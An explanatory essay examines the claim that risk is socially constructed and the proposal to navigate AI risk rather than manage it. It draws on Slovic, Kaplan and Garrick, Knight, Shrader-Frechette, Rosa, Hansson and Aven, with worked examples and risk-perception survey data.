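# Risk as a social construct, and the case for navigating risk rather than managing it

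## What the two claims say

In everyday English, risk is the chance that something bad will happen. Engineers, insurers and regulators gave the word narrower meanings so that they could calculate with it, and by 1981 the study of risk had its own journal, *Risk Analysis*. Psychologists and anthropologists also studied risk, and many of them doubted that what the engineers measured existed independently of the people measuring it. That doubt led to the claim that risk is a social construct. Some scholars now pair it with a second claim, that people should navigate risk rather than manage it when a technology changes faster than anyone can predict its effects.

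The standard wording of the first claim comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic (1999), who argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". Reactors have melted down, and some chemicals cause cancer. But Slovic held that when people say how large a risk is, they mix science with judgement shaped by psychology, culture and politics.

Andrew Maynard, a physicist by training who directs the Risk Innovation Lab at Arizona State University, applied this to artificial intelligence in an online thread in November 2023. He wrote that anyone approaching AI risk has to accept that risk is inevitable, that it is a social construct, and that dealing with it requires agreement on what is acceptable. He made the second claim most plainly a month later, at a seminar in Washington. He thinks nobody can stop the arrival of transformative AI,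 and ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024) quotes him as saying, "All we can do is steer it." His slides for the seminar, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), have a section headed "Navigating the AI Technology Transition".

### Hazard, exposure and harm

The toxic solvent in a drum is a hazard because it can damage a person's liver. While the drum stays sealed, nobody breathes the vapour and nobody falls ill. A worker who opens it in a closed room is exposed to the vapour, and any liver damage that follows is the harm. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), Maynard described this as the official way to think about risk, in which a chemical has a potential to do damage and exposure turns that potential into a probability.

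A factory can therefore reduce the risk without changing the hazard, by ventilating the room or handing out masks. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) made the same point in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* with the example of the ocean, which is a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on a liner. They wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards can make a risk arbitrarily small but never zero. An engineer with no interest in social construction can therefore still agree with Maynard that risk is inevitable.

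Maynard complains that nobody has settled what each of these terms means for AI. Toxicologists can test a solvent, but with a language model the hazard might be the model itself, one capability such as finding flaws in software, or an employer's decision to screen applicants with it. Exposure could mean talking to the model, or being a patient in a hospital whose computers someone has used the model to break into.

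People have proposed answers. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed the formulas on offer and quoted one from Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, which adds up, over every hazardous event $h$, four quantities multiplied together:

$$R = \sum_h P_h \, S_h \, E_h \, V_h$$

Here $P_h$ is the probability of the event, $S_h$ its severity, $E_h$ the exposure to it and $V_h$ the vulnerability of whoever is exposed.

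None of the formulas they found had a term for how well the operators, the organisation and the AI system work together, so they added a factor between 0 and 2 that scales the whole risk down or up. Untrained operators in a firm that puts speed before safety would push the factor above 1 and so raise the risk. Engineers have not settled the vocabulary, since they are still adding terms to the equation, and Maynard looks right on this point.

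### Probability combined with severity

The usual technical definition of risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Many people combine the two by multiplying them, but Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. A one-in-ten chance of 10 deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both give one expected death, yet hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk.

Kaplan and Garrick proposed that a risk analysis answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario $s_i$ then has a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

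$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

For the solvent store, with invented figures and at most one of these accidents in any year, the set might look like this.

| What can happen | Probability in a year | People injured | Probability of at least this many injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker spills a drum | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1101 |
| The store catches fire | 0.01 | 10 | 0.0101 |
| Vapour drifts over the town | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

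Each row multiplies out to 0.1 injuries a year, so the total is 0.3. A manager who sees only that total cannot tell that one row describes an accident that would fill the local hospital. Plotting the last column against the number injured gives what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve. They considered the curve itself to be the risk and thought a single number was not enough to describe it. They added that one curve is not enough either, and that a full account takes a family of curves. Hendrycks's formula is a sum of products, so it yields the kind of single number they warned against.

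Kaplan and Garrick also answered an objection that critics had raised against the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of nuclear accidents. The critics said that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the worrying scenarios are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a last row to the table, "other", whose probability the analyst must estimate like that of any other row. The analyst always has some evidence for this estimate, because nothing in that row has happened yet. They also replied that whatever a country builds in place of reactors will have unlisted scenarios too. Both replies are sound but limited. The unlisted part may be much larger for one option than for another, and the fact that nothing in it has happened yet is weak evidence about a technology that is two years old.

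### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Sixty years earlier, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) had reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A haulier who moves 100,000 drums a year, and whose records show that one in a thousand leaks, faces risk in Knight's sense. He cannot say which drums will leak, but he can budget for about a hundred of them, and the losses become a fixed cost like fuel. If he carries the first shipment of a new compound in a new type of container, he faces uncertainty, because he knows that it might leak but has no record from which to work out the odds.

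Many risk researchers use "ambiguity" for situations where people disagree about which outcomes matter. (Decision theorists often use it for unknown odds, which Knight called uncertainty.) Self-driving cars provoke this kind of disagreement about outcomes, which better crash statistics would not settle. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, complained that engineers treat the cars as a problem of maximising benefits and minimising casualties. He thought it far more important to debate what sort of world the cars would bring about.

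Ignorance means knowing neither the range of outcomes nor their odds, which Stilgoe takes to be typical of new technologies. His example is Henry Ford, who could not have imagined that fifty years later large parts of America would have been rebuilt around cars, with a catastrophic toll on public health.

Kaplan and Garrick would not have accepted Knight's distinction. They used "probability" to mean a degree of belief, which they calibrated against a lottery. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence anyone has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of a thousand. On this view, a shortage of data is the reason to use probability. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. An analyst with no reason to favour either colour can assign a probability of one half to drawing red from either urn. Most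 people still prefer to bet on the first urn, and decision theorists have long disputed whether this is a mistake.

The dispute matters for the second claim because people who want to navigate AI risk rather than manage it usually say that AI mostly involves what Knight called uncertainty, where probabilities can't be measured. Specialists use the term "deep uncertainty" when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. If a careful analyst can always produce a usable probability, fewer situations count as deep uncertainty.

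### Two senses of "socially constructed"

In the weak sense, the harm is real, but people choose which harms count, how to measure them and how much to accept. Luusua and Ylipulli (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Risk in Design*, give the example of urban pollution and asthma. Anyone who sets out to calculate that risk has already judged that the lives of people with asthma are valuable. But doctors and statisticians still have to find out how many extra asthma attacks happen in a week of heavy pollution.

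In the strong sense, a risk has no size independent of the people and institutions that define it. Slovic comes close to this view in *The Psychology of risk*, writing that the dangers are real but "there is no such thing as 'real risk' or 'objective risk'". The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky take a similar view. As Luusua and Ylipulli report it, risk consists of representations that a group shares, so it is always a cultural product.

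Suppose a town drinks from a contaminated well that nobody suspects, and over a lifetime the water gives one resident in a hundred a cancer they would otherwise have escaped. A risk realist, who thinks the size of a risk does not depend on anyone's beliefs about it, will say that the risk was one in a hundred all along and the whole town was wrong. Someone who holds the weak sense can agree, adding only that counting cancers over a lifetime was a choice. Someone who holds the strong sense agrees that people fell ill but denies that there was a risk of any particular size before somebody framed it as one. Only the weak sense is compatible with realism, and refuting the strong sense does not refute it.

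Kaplan and Garrick, like the strong constructionists, wrote that risk is relative to the observer, but on their account it varies with the observer's information, and culture plays no part. Their example was a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have seen no risk in reaching for his letters, while anyone who knew about the snake would have seen a great deal. They concluded that "absolute risk" always ends up being somebody else's perceived risk. But they also quoted the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with the same total knowledge must assign the same probabilities. If the man were told about the snake, the disagreement would end.

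The sociologist Gene Rosa looked for a middle position. He defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. On this definition, the situation exists in the world, but its value comes from people. Maynard's working definition is similar and requires only the weak sense of "social construct". He treats risk as a threat to something of value, which includes a person's job, beliefs and sense of identity as well as health and the environment. He calls this approach "risk innovation".

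### Controlling, managing and navigating

Controlling a risk means keeping it within a limit fixed in advance. For example, a shipowner might set a route before the voyage and forbid the captain to leave it, or to sail at all in waves above four metres. Risk management is a cycle of identifying, estimating, reducing and monitoring risks against a stated limit. Under this approach, the owner sets the same destination and wave limit but expects the captain to watch the weather, estimate the danger each morning and change course when she has to.

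In the second claim, navigating means sailing with a poor chart. The captain moves in short legs that she can reverse, measures the depth as she goes, and lets the people on board reconsider which port they want. For AI, Maynard said this would take lessons from past technologies, early and broad public involvement in innovation, his own value-based view of risk, "agile regulation" that keeps pace with the industry, and a general willingness to think differently.

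Much of this is ordinary good practice. Any competent risk manager corrects course every day, as the second captain does. Flehmig and colleagues note that emerging standards and the EU's AI Act call for risk assessment and management throughout a system's life. *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* describes the risk manager's job as balancing the pursuit of opportunities against the avoidance of losses and disasters. Practice can fall short of this. Willumsen, Oehmen and Ernstsen (2018), in *Reconceptualizing Design Risk Management as a Learning Strategy*, found that people in companies saw risk management as killing good ideas too early, and proposed running it as a way of learning instead.

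Managing and navigating risk therefore differ in degree. They differ in how much the parties fix before they start and in whether the parties can revise the limit and the goal along the way. Criticizing managers who measure once and then stop looking is a weak argument for navigation, because it addresses only a poor form of management.

### Why neither claim implies the other

A person can accept that risk is a social construct and still want firm control. A parliament that believes "acceptable" is entirely a human decision may decide that no private stock of nerve gas is acceptable, and send the police to enforce the ban. Slovic's remedy in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* was to involve more of the public in assessing risks and deciding about them, and the public may well vote for a strict limit. Maynard's thread is also compatible with firm control, since once people have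 agreed on what is acceptable, they have the fixed limit that control requires.

The reverse combination is just as coherent. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that rules for new technologies be updated by default as regulators learn, because information is scarce at the start and the technologies keep changing. A thoroughgoing realist could accept this whole argument, because a risk can have a definite size that nobody has yet measured.

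The first claim can support the second. If the size of a risk depends partly on what people value, and their values shift, there is a reason to keep the limits open to revision. But this argument assumes that values do shift and that ordinary lawmaking is too slow to keep up. A survey in which experts and the public define risk differently is relevant to the first claim but not the second. Evidence on the second would come from comparing how fixed and adjustable plans have turned out.

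## Conceptual arguments that risk is socially constructed

Someone has to decide what to calculate before anyone can calculate a risk, and Slovic based his argument that risk is socially constructed on such decisions. He made the argument with the economist Howard Kunreuther in 1997 and on his own in 1999. In *Science, Values, and Risk*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) found judgement at every stage of a risk assessment, from framing the problem to reporting the result.

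### The choices behind a risk estimate

Suppose a company wants to build a waste incinerator outside a town, and the council hires an analyst to assess the risk. She first has to frame the problem. She could study only the chimney smoke, or also the lorries that bring the waste and the landfill site the incinerator would replace. Then she chooses endpoints, the kinds of harm she will count. She might count only deaths, or also asthma attacks and birth defects.

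Next she estimates exposure. Her answer depends on whether she assumes residents stay in the town all their lives or move away after ten years. She also needs a dose-response relationship, which is an estimate of how much harm each amount of smoke does. For many chemicals, the only evidence comes from rats that breathed far higher doses than the town will, so she has to choose a curve to extend the results to lower doses. Finally, she chooses a measure, such as deaths per year or deaths per ton of waste.

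Another competent analyst could choose differently at every step and give the council a different number. Kunreuther and Slovic thought people had invented the concept of risk to help them cope with the dangers and uncertainties of life. They concluded that risk does not exist "out there" for someone to measure.

Even a plain count of deaths carries a value judgement. It gives the death of a ninety-year-old the same weight as the death of a child, whereas a count of years of life lost gives the child's death much more. A count of deaths also doesn't distinguish between a worker who knew the danger and took the job for the pay and a neighbour whom nobody asked to accept it. Kunreuther and Slovic asked whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 deaths in one plane crash. An analyst who adds up deaths treats them as equivalent, perhaps without noticing.

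Multiplying deaths by their probability, which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading, adds another judgement. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, quotes a calculation in which a meltdown that kills 50,000 people makes up only about two per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents, because it is so improbable. He objects that this way of weighing harms is controversial. A person who thinks society should make a special effort to avoid losing a whole city is disagreeing about values rather than making an arithmetical mistake.

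Only some of the analyst's choices can be tested against evidence. If she leaves out asthma, a parent can call that callous, but no experiment will prove her wrong. If she assumes that the wind blows away from the town when it blows towards it, she has made an error that anyone can demonstrate with a weathervane. Kunreuther and Slovic called both kinds of choice subjective. Because somebody has to make these judgements, they concluded that there is no "real risk" for the judgements to match. That conclusion is plausible for the choice of endpoints, but it doesn't follow for the direction of the wind.

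### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Kunreuther and Slovic took their clearest example from the risk analysts Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less risky measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly riskier measured by deaths per employee. The figures in this table are invented, but they show the same pattern.

| Invented figures | 1950 | 1970 |
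|---|---|---|
| Deaths in accidents | 500 | 200 |
| Coal mined (million tons) | 500 | 500 |
| Miners | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.25 | 1.33 |

In this industry, the owners replaced miners with machines. Deaths fell by 60 per cent, but the workforce fell by 62.5 per cent, so each remaining miner was slightly more likely to die. If $D$ is the number of deaths, $T$ the tonnage and $M$ the number of miners, then

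$$\frac{D}{T} = \frac{D}{M} \times \frac{M}{T}$$

The last term, the number of miners needed to dig a million tons, fell from 800 to 300, which more than offset the small rise in $D/M$.

Kunreuther and Slovic thought deaths per ton was the better measure for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, and that deaths per thousand employees might be more relevant to a labour leader. They are right that facts about the mine do not determine which measure to use. But the two measures do not conflict, because anyone who knows the tonnage and the size of the workforce can convert one into the other. A mine owner who said deaths per miner had fallen when they had risen would be wrong from every point of view. Similarly, Norway is larger than Bangladesh by area and far smaller by population, but this does not make the size of a country a matter of opinion. The question "How risky is coal mining?"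 is incomplete until someone specifies for whom and per what, but the answer then depends on the mines.

### Why the definition matters so much

In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic concluded from examples like this that whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution, and he called defining risk "an exercise in power".

The coal figures show how this could happen. A minister might have to choose between mining the same 500 million tons by hand with 400,000 miners or by machine with 150,000. If the law requires her to choose the method with fewer deaths per ton, she will choose machines. She will choose hand mining if the law instead specifies fewer deaths per thousand miners, even though that method kills 300 more people a year. Whoever drafted the law determined the result by choosing the measure, without anyone having to falsify the figures.

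Slovic is right about this, and readers of a risk assessment should ask who chose the measure. But his point about power doesn't depend on the strong sense of "socially constructed". A critic of the second law will point to the 300 extra deaths, and this objection works only because the deaths occur whichever definition the law adopts.

Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), engineers at Colorado State University, make a similar political argument in *Beyond the Triplet* while stating explicitly that hazards are real. They take from the political theorist Langdon Winner the idea that the word "risk" can itself favour industry. When officials call something a risk, rather than a hazard or a danger, they invite long analyses during which the hazard remains, and the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that the risk is unacceptable.

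But Troxell and colleagues also hold that a brittle component or an unstable slope can cause harm even if no analyst has identified it. They think politics enters mainly when people turn a hazard into a risk. One analyst may treat a chemical store as a hazard because it could explode, and another because it could contaminate the groundwater. Both descriptions can be correct, but they lead to different studies and probably different safety measures.

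### Risk as a game

Slovic's best-known analogy compares risk to a game. He and Kunreuther took it from the philosopher Paul Thompson and Wesley Dean, whose *Competing Conceptions of Risk* (1996) contrasted two views of what kind of concept risk is.

On the traditional view, probability and consequences define a risk, and its other features are secondary. Every eye has a colour, and people may care a great deal about it, but colour does not determine whether something is an eye. Similarly, people may be angrier about a risk that somebody imposed on them, but the traditional analyst will say that their anger does not determine whether they are at risk.

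The other view, which Thompson and Dean called contextualist, is that the concept of risk is more like the concept of a game. Many games have opponents, time limits and a way to win, but no single feature makes something a game. Patience has no opponent, chess at home has no time limit, and nobody wins at catch. A contextualist likewise thinks that probability, voluntariness, fairness and intention are features a risk may have, but that none is essential.

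Kunreuther and Slovic added that people must negotiate the rules of the "risk game" for each decision. Slovic used this to explain why technical approaches often fail when scientists and the public disagree about radiation or chemicals. The two sides follow different rules, so one side's assessment of the risk means little to the other.

The analogy has two problems. The first is that risk does seem to have at least one essential feature. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists five technical meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, its statistical expectation value, and the fact that somebody is deciding with known probabilities. Hansson says that in all five, something must be unknown. If a building is certain to collapse tonight, an engineer would not ordinarily tell the tenants that there is a risk of collapse. A contextualist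 could accept this and reply that uncertainty is broader than probability, but would then have to give up the claim that risk has no essential feature.

The other problem is that people negotiate the rules of a game but not the result of a match. Football officials invented the offside rule and have rewritten it several times, but under any given version, whether a striker was offside is a fact that the referee can get wrong. If risk is like this, it is socially constructed in the weak sense that people choose what to count and how to count it, and then discover the answer.

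Kunreuther and Slovic liked the analogy for a practical reason. In the 1980s, developers proposed 34 solid-waste incinerators in California and had to cancel or postpone 28 of them. Only 6 of 81 applications for hazardous-waste facilities led to construction. Kunreuther and Slovic recommended that residents investigate each proposal themselves, negotiate the terms, and be free to refuse. They argued that more science on its own would probably make such conflicts worse.

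This may be good advice, but it doesn't depend on whether risk has an objective size. A town's residents can fully accept the experts' estimate and still refuse an incinerator because they would breathe the smoke from a nearby city's rubbish.

### Four sociological versions

In *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area*, Zinn and Taylor-Gooby write that interest in psychological and sociological approaches arose because people realised that accidents were not simply technical matters, and because members of the public increasingly opposed innovations. Sociologists and anthropologists then developed several theories of how societies construct risk. These theories are easy to confuse, but each would lead a researcher to ask a different question about the incinerator.

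In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and that how it is organised shapes which ones it selects. The Lele, whom Douglas had studied in central Africa, suffered from many tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. Douglas and Wildavsky thought modern Americans were selective in the same way. They divided American society into a "center" of markets and hierarchies and a "border" of voluntary groups, which included much of the environmental movement. They suggested that a border group has little hold over its members and keeps them together by pointing to an outside enemy, such as a polluting corporation.

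*Risk Society*, by the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, appeared in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. Beck argued that industry produces the typical hazards of modern life, and that people often can't see, smell or taste them. A farmer needs a scientist to tell him whether his milk is radioactive, so whoever controls the science has a great deal of influence over who counts as a victim. Unlike Douglas and Wildavsky, Beck thought people were more worried because industry really had created new and larger dangers.

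Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, used "risk" for a possible loss that people attribute to a decision, and "danger" for one that they attribute to their environment. The smoke is therefore a risk for the company's directors, who chose to build the incinerator, but a danger for the neighbours, who did not. Luhmann illustrated the distinction with umbrellas. Before umbrellas existed, getting wet was a danger. Now a person who leaves the umbrella at home risks getting wet, and a person who takes it along risks leaving it somewhere. When Slovic says that danger is real, he means the physical harm, whereas Luhmann's danger is as much a matter of attribution as his risk.

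Stephen Hilgartner, an American sociologist of science, would ask how people came to see the incinerator as risky. In a 1992 essay, he argued that the definition of a risk consists of an object, a harm, and a causal link between them, and that people have to put all three together. For decades, for example, American safety campaigners blamed road deaths mainly on bad drivers. In the 1960s, critics such as Ralph Nader persuaded Congress to look at the car as well, including steering columns that could impale the driver in a crash. Officials who blame the car as well as the driver can tell manufacturers to redesign it, in addition to paying for driving lessons. In the town with the incinerator, campaigners might link the children's asthma to the chimney, while the company might link it to diesel traffic on the ring road.

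Luhmann's and Hilgartner's arguments are consistent with the weak sense. Luhmann describes how people assign responsibility, and a toxicologist could accept all of this without changing any estimates. Hilgartner explains how people come to accept a causal link, which leaves open whether the link exists. If traffic causes the asthma, closing the incinerator won't cure it, however persuasive the campaigners were.

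Beck sometimes went further. In a podcast from the University of Stavanger (2025), the Norwegian risk scientist Terje Aven quotes him as writing that "perceptions of risk and risk are not different things, but one and the same". Aven replies that this makes no sense, because people's perceptions include how much they like or dread something, which a professional assessment should leave out. The claim also conflicts with Beck's own complaint that modern hazards poison people who cannot perceive them. If risk and the perception of risk were the same thing, radioactive milk would carry no risk until somebody detected the radiation.

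Douglas and Wildavsky also made claims in the strong sense, and these drew the fiercest reply.

### Shrader-Frechette against the relativists

In *Risk and Rationality*, the American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991) argues against two extreme views of risk. She divides risk assessment into three stages: identifying a hazard, estimating how much harm it may do, and evaluating whether the risk is acceptable. She places "naive positivists" at one extreme, such as the engineers Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple, who thought a mathematical rule could settle the third stage, for example by declaring every risk below a certain probability insignificant. She places Douglas and Wildavsky at the other, quoting them as saying that risk is "a collective construct" and that "any form of life can be justified". She begins her reply to them by saying that "Constructs don't kill people", but that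 faulty reactors and badly stored toxic chemicals do.

Her most important argument is that if every evaluation of a risk is as good as every other, nobody can criticise one. A company could dump solvent in a river and say that its own view of the danger is just as valid as that of the people downstream, and a regulator would have no grounds for fining it. Similarly, if no estimate of a risk can be wrong, nobody can criticise an official who understates one, and the victims lose their best means of defending themselves.

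She also accuses Douglas and Wildavsky of inconsistency. They wrote that nobody could say whether the center or the border had the better view of risk, yet they admitted to a "bias toward the center" and treated environmentalists' fears as more suspect than other people's.

Douglas and Wildavsky had also argued that more research reveals more ignorance, so that in choosing between risks "subjective values must take priority". Shrader-Frechette calls this an all-or-nothing argument because it treats imperfect knowledge as useless. As a counterexample, she notes that shoe shop assistants in the 1950s X-rayed customers' feet to check the fit. Epidemiologists later showed that ionising radiation is harmful, and the shops stopped. They stopped because the assistants, or the officials who regulated them, had learned of the harm, not because their culture had changed.

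A weaker argument of hers is that insurance companies would go out of business if the relativists were right. Insurers survive because some estimates of probability are better than others. But Douglas and Wildavsky could accept this and still say that culture determines which well-estimated dangers a society acts on.

Shrader-Frechette also points out that promises and contracts are social constructs, yet people can reason about them and are bound by them. A defender of the strong sense could use this to answer her main argument, by saying that risk is constructed in the way a contract is, so people can be wrong about it. This is a fair reply, but risk differs from a contract in one respect. The parties to a contract can change it by agreeing to, whereas the residents of the town with the contaminated well would get cancer at the same rate even if they all agreed that the water was safe.

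Her own position, "scientific proceduralism", lies between the extremes. She thinks an evaluation of risk is objective to the extent that it survives criticism from scientists and from the laypeople who bear the risk, changes when new facts about probabilities emerge, and helps explain and predict the risks and people's responses to them. She wanted to give more power to the people most likely to be harmed. Slovic, who denied that there is any objective risk, also wanted more public participation, while Douglas and Wildavsky used their relativism against environmental campaigners. So a person's view on whether risk is constructed doesn't reliably predict how much say they think the public should have.

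### How a risk can involve values and still be real

Gene Rosa was a realist about risk, although his definition of it refers to human values, which can sound constructionist. In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, Rosa (1998) called his position "Reconstructed Realism". It combines "ontological realism", the view that risks exist in the world whether or not anyone knows about them, with "epistemological hierarchicalism", the view that some claims to knowledge about risks are better than others.

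On Rosa's definition, risk depends partly on what people value, but it can exist without their recognising it. A loose cliff on an uninhabited island poses no risk if nobody values anything beneath it. If fifty families build houses there, it does pose a risk, because they value their lives and homes. The risk exists even if they wrongly believe the cliff is solid. Similarly, bindweed is a weed only because gardeners don't want it, yet it can spread through a garden for a whole summer before the gardener notices.

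Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, objected that if risk is a state of the world, as Rosa defines it, nobody can say whether it is high or low, or compare two options. They instead defined risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity with respect to something that humans value. Their objection is sound to the extent that Rosa's definition establishes that the cliff is a risk but not how large a risk it is. A risk realist wants the size to be independent of opinion too, so she needs a further fact, such as the rate at which cliffs of this kind shed rock.

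Hansson's 2004 article gives a numerical example. In it, a thousand people are exposed to chemical A, which gives five of them a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify all five victims. Another thousand people are exposed to chemical C, which raises their rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent. This also causes five extra cancers, but doctors can't tell which five, and statisticians can't be confident that there are any, because chance would produce 105 or more cases about one time in three without the chemical.

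Even large effects can go undetected in this way. Hansson says that, as a rule of thumb, epidemiologists can reliably detect a rise in a disease only if it is at least about ten per cent of the normal rate. For a disease that kills one person in ten, an extra death for every hundred people exposed may therefore go unnoticed even in the most sensitive studies. In 1996, the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation-safety professionals, advised its members not to quantify the risk from radiation below a certain dose, partly because nobody can detect harm at that level. Hansson calls this position untenable.

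Hansson stipulates that C causes five cancers, so a constructionist could fairly object that he has assumed what he needs to prove. But Slovic would find the stipulation hard to reject, because he holds that danger is real. If C gives cancer to five people in a thousand, the danger has a size that stays the same whether or not anybody has framed, measured or negotiated it. Slovic's claim that danger is real is therefore hard to reconcile with a strong reading of his claim that risk is socially constructed.

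Hansson accepts that values have a place in working out the facts. He describes checking a revolver, finding it empty, and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he says no. The higher stakes don't change whether the revolver is loaded, but they make him want more certainty. Similarly, how much evidence a regulator should demand before calling a chemical dangerous depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

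Several writers hold a middle view of this kind. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, concludes that risk is both "fact-laden and value-laden", and that objectivists and constructionists have each tried to simplify the concept by leaving out half of it. The constructionists he rejects treat risk as independent of physical facts, which is a more extreme view than Slovic's. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, accepts that people can describe any risk in several ways and that every description involves values. But she argues for keeping objectivity as an ideal, in a version from feminist epistemology that takes account of context.

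Aven distinguishes risk from the assessment of risk. He quotes Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard and calls assessing risk "necessarily a social and political exercise". *The Songlines of Risk* (Jasanoff, 1999) describes risk itself as the embodiment of deeply held cultural values and beliefs. Aven accepts the quoted passage as a description of assessments. When an analyst says that an accident has a probability below one per cent, she is making a judgement that social factors influence, although scientific procedures can reduce their influence. But he does not think it follows that the concept of risk is a social construction. Aven also criticises experts who rely only on probabilities and historical data, and he thinks laypeople sometimes judge a risk better because they take more of the uncertainty into account.

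Kunreuther and Slovic themselves wrote that technical analysis is "vital" for making decisions about risk better informed, which suggests that there is something for the analysis to get right. Most of what Slovic wrote fits the weak sense better than the strong one, though a few sentences are exceptions.

### Where the strong sense has a better case

In *Hard facts and erratic people*, the geographer John Adams (1997) recalls that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, tried and failed to write a report on risk management because the authors could not agree whether risk was "actual" or "culturally constructed". Adams thought that both sides had mixed up different kinds of risk. He proposed distinguishing between risks that people perceive directly, as when they climb a tree, risks that they perceive through science, and "virtual" risks, which scientists don't know about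 or can't agree on.

His distinction helps show which premises could support the strong sense. The premises about endpoints, measures and power do not, and neither do the sociologists' accounts of how groups select dangers or assign responsibility, because all of them are compatible with a fixed number of people getting cancer from the well. The best support is Kunreuther and Slovic's brief point that an engineer's risk estimate for a nuclear accident rests on a theoretical model whose assumptions and inputs somebody had to choose.

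The realist can point to frequencies for lung cancer or road accidents, but there are none for the first reactor of a new design. One expert may put the chance of a meltdown at one in a thousand per year and another at one in a million. If the reactor runs for ten years without an accident, neither will be surprised, since even the first expert thought that 99 per cent likely. If it melts down in the third year, the first expert looks better, but the second can say that she was unlucky. It is hard to say what fact about the reactor would make either number correct. Some philosophers think there is such a fact, a physical tendency or propensity in the reactor itself, and others think there are only degrees of belief.

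If the second group is right, the probability of a one-off event has no value apart from somebody's judgement, which is close to the strong sense. But this conclusion comes from the philosophy of probability and doesn't depend on any claim about culture. It also applies only to risks without a relevant record, so it doesn't apply to coal mining or lung cancer. Even the estimates it does apply to can be criticised. An expert who makes hundreds of forecasts about new machines builds up a record. If one in ten of the accidents she rated at one in a thousand happen, her estimates are far too low, and people who share none of her values can point this out.

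## Surveys and experiments on how people and experts judge risk

Slovic collected people's judgements of risk for two decades before he called risk socially constructed, and he offered the results as evidence. They show that engineers and laypeople, men and women, and conservatives and egalitarians often disagree about the same hazard. A risk realist can accept these findings, because people also disagree about questions that have a definite answer. The studies therefore matter mainly because they help explain why people disagree.

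### Thirty hazards

The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to infer how much risk people accept, on the assumption that society has already settled on tolerable trade-offs. Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues asked people directly. In 1978 they published a survey in which 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies. The members thought most of the current risks were too high, which suggests that the level of risk people live with is a poor guide to what they find acceptable.

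Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein described a larger comparison in *Rating the Risks* (1979). They gave the same 30 items to League members, students, members of a business and professional club, and 15 professional risk experts. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. Some of the resulting ranks follow, with 1 as the riskiest.

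| | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The researchers found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) report in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that the experts' scores correlated with those estimates at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations for the three lay groups were between 0.50 and 0.62.

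Ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain the whole difference. League members and students gave nuclear power the highest score for risk, but their estimate of the deaths it causes in an average year was the lowest on the list. They were worried about a bad year, and almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year turned out to be disastrous. More than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study had put the immediate deaths from the worst credible accident at 3,300. This part of the disagreement was about a factual question, how much harm a reactor can do.

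The researchers also had everyone rate each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether they dread it. League members' and students' ratings of dread and lethality, together with their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted their risk scores almost perfectly. The experts rated the characteristics much as the laypeople did, but their risk scores were unrelated to those ratings.

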